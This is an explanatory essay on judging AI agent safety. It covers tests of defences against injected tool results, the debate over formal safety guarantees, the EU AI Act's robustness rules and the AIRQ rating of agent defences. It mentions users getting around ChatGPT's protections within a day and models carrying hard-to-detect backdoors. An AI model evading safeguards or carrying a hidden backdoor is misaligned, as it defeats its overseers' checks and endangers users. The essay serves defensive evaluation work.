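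The test on other systems is stronger evidence. Qi and colleagues applied the same two measures, unchanged, to the 13 systems and the 100 scenarios. The risk-weighted score improved for all 13, and two had no violations left. Qwen3-32B improved only from 0.462 to 0.443, because most of its failures came from harmful requests made directly by the user, which labelling tool results cannot stop.

A set of 100 scenarios is too small to show that severe failures are rare. A system that passes all 22 safety scenarios could still fail up to 13% of similar ones. The scenarios all use one artificial environment with five simulated tools, so measures that work there may not work elsewhere. Qi and colleagues want weights based on records of real use, but their published risk score uses only their own severity ratings.

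### Should high-stakes systems need a guarantee?

The managers of the invoice company accepted a mixture of proof, tests and a limited bank balance. For more dangerous systems, some researchers want the judgement to rest mainly on a quantitative guarantee. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes three parts such a guarantee needs. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

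Dalrymple and colleagues mainly argue that tests cannot rule out failures nobody has found. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got around its protections within a day of its release. A model could also carry a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect. They compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but with better engineering theory the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade. They want developers of sufficiently dangerous systems to carry the burden of proof. Tegmark, a co-author of the paper, goes further in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, arguing that artificial general intelligence should be illegal without quantitative safety bounds, as drugs are.

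Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that a proof applies to symbols and not to the physical world. For example, engineers proved that the software on the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 had no internal errors of certain kinds, but not that the spacecraft would land safely. According to an analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave the other 80%. He also argues that a world model would have to simulate a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, to predict whether a new virus harms people. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar argument in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* and estimates that the necessary biology is a thousand years of progress away.

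Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

This guarantee weakens quickly as the number of steps grows, as does an agent's chance of finishing a long task. Someone also has to estimate ε from tests. The world model can allow for every possible action by the people involved instead of predicting what they will do. The proof then holds however they behave, but the system may have to be very cautious.

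They also argue that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write assumptions down, and the invoice company benefited from doing so, but writing them down does not make an accurate model possible. They argue less convincingly that any AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably must be working in a world that can be modelled. This argument is weaker because an attacker needs to understand only one route to success, while a defender's model has to cover all of them.

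A proof helps a developer check that a system works as specified, but it doesn't help define the system's purpose, which Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists as a separate area of research. Nobody has a precise definition of harmful advice, for example. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a measurable substitute may match people's judgement in ordinary cases but fail once a capable system optimises for it. They propose specifying the behaviour of the whole system, which can be easier than specifying each part. A developer can define a collision between cars without defining what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly. The invoice company likewise limited payments without defining what it means to understand an invoice.

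Much of the disagreement is about scope. A reader of Dickson's essay objects that he attacks broad guarantees about all DNA, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a synthesis machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This narrower guarantee doesn't require a simulated human body, but it also doesn't stop the machine from making a dangerous sequence that nobody has listed. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports verified software but does not accept it as a substitute for other safety work.

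On present evidence, guarantees are practical for narrow claims about software but not for broad claims about effects on people. AI tools may make proofs much easier to produce, as Dalrymple and colleagues expect, but proofs about effects on people would still need a model of human biology that we lack.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Developers must state accuracy figures in the instructions for use. The systems must cope as well as possible with errors and faults, and those that keep learning must limit the risk that their own biased outputs distort later training. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial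 examples and attacks on confidentiality.

The article sets no minimum score and does not require a proof, so developers and assessors must decide what level is appropriate. It does not apply yet. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and the later one is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. A tumour classifier sold as a medical device would probably fall under the later date. The invoice agent is probably not high-risk, because the list does not include ordinary bookkeeping.

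Developers cannot meet Article 15 by installing a standard defence. In NIST's 2025 catalogue of attacks, Vassilev and colleagues describe designing defences as an ad hoc process that can fail, partly because many machine learning tasks have no method with proven security. Defences can also reduce accuracy, and large models are hard to verify. For these reasons, the researchers suggest that organisations look beyond adversarial testing and decide how much risk they can tolerate in a particular use, as the invoice company did when it set its $50,000 limit.

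### How many claimed defences can buyers check?

A company that buys a finished agent often cannot see how its defences work. Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026) assessed 100 agents in *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (AIRQ) and concluded that 83% of claimed defences are not publicly verifiable. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* reports the same figure as a lack of independent verification. Neelou told the site that independent verification here means evidence from public sources rather than confidential documents from the vendor.

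Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* describes a method in which AI models collect public documents about each agent and give up to 3 points for each of five defences: input filters, isolation from other systems, limits on actions, output filters and monitoring. A defence can get 3 points only if there is public evidence for it, such as published research or inspectable code. It can get at most 2 if the evidence is the vendor's own technical documentation, and at most 1 if it is inferred from the agent's design. Other AI models check the scores, and people review the flagged results and approve the final list.

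The 83% is therefore a share of points awarded, and it measures how much outsiders can check. The researchers did not attack the agents, so an unverified defence may still work. Some of the other 17% may be weak evidence, because it includes documented compliance with standards. In the same data, vendors' compliance certificates had almost no correlation with their agents' scores on the four defences other than monitoring.

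AIRQ also has weaknesses. Neelou and colleagues write that isolation is among the least verifiable defences, but according to the description of the method, confidence in the isolation scores is high because outsiders can verify them from an agent's architecture. Adversa AI's press release *AIRQ* (2026) calls the rating independent, although the company sells AI security.

The overall AIRQ score also shows how a single number can mislead. It combines the attack surface A (how easily someone can compromise the agent), the blast radius B (how much damage a compromised agent can do) and the total defence points D:

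$$\text{AIRQ}=\frac{B\,(A\,D/7+5)}{A+5}.$$

With 7 of the 15 defence points, an agent's overall score equals its blast radius, B. An agent with a blast radius of 8, rated critical, then gets an overall score of 8, rated minimal risk. The designers intended the score to reward powerful agents with adequate defences, but a vendor can reach 7 points through its own documentation alone. Neelou and colleagues advise buyers to ask for red-team results showing that a defence blocks attacks, and to fail any defence that only detects them.
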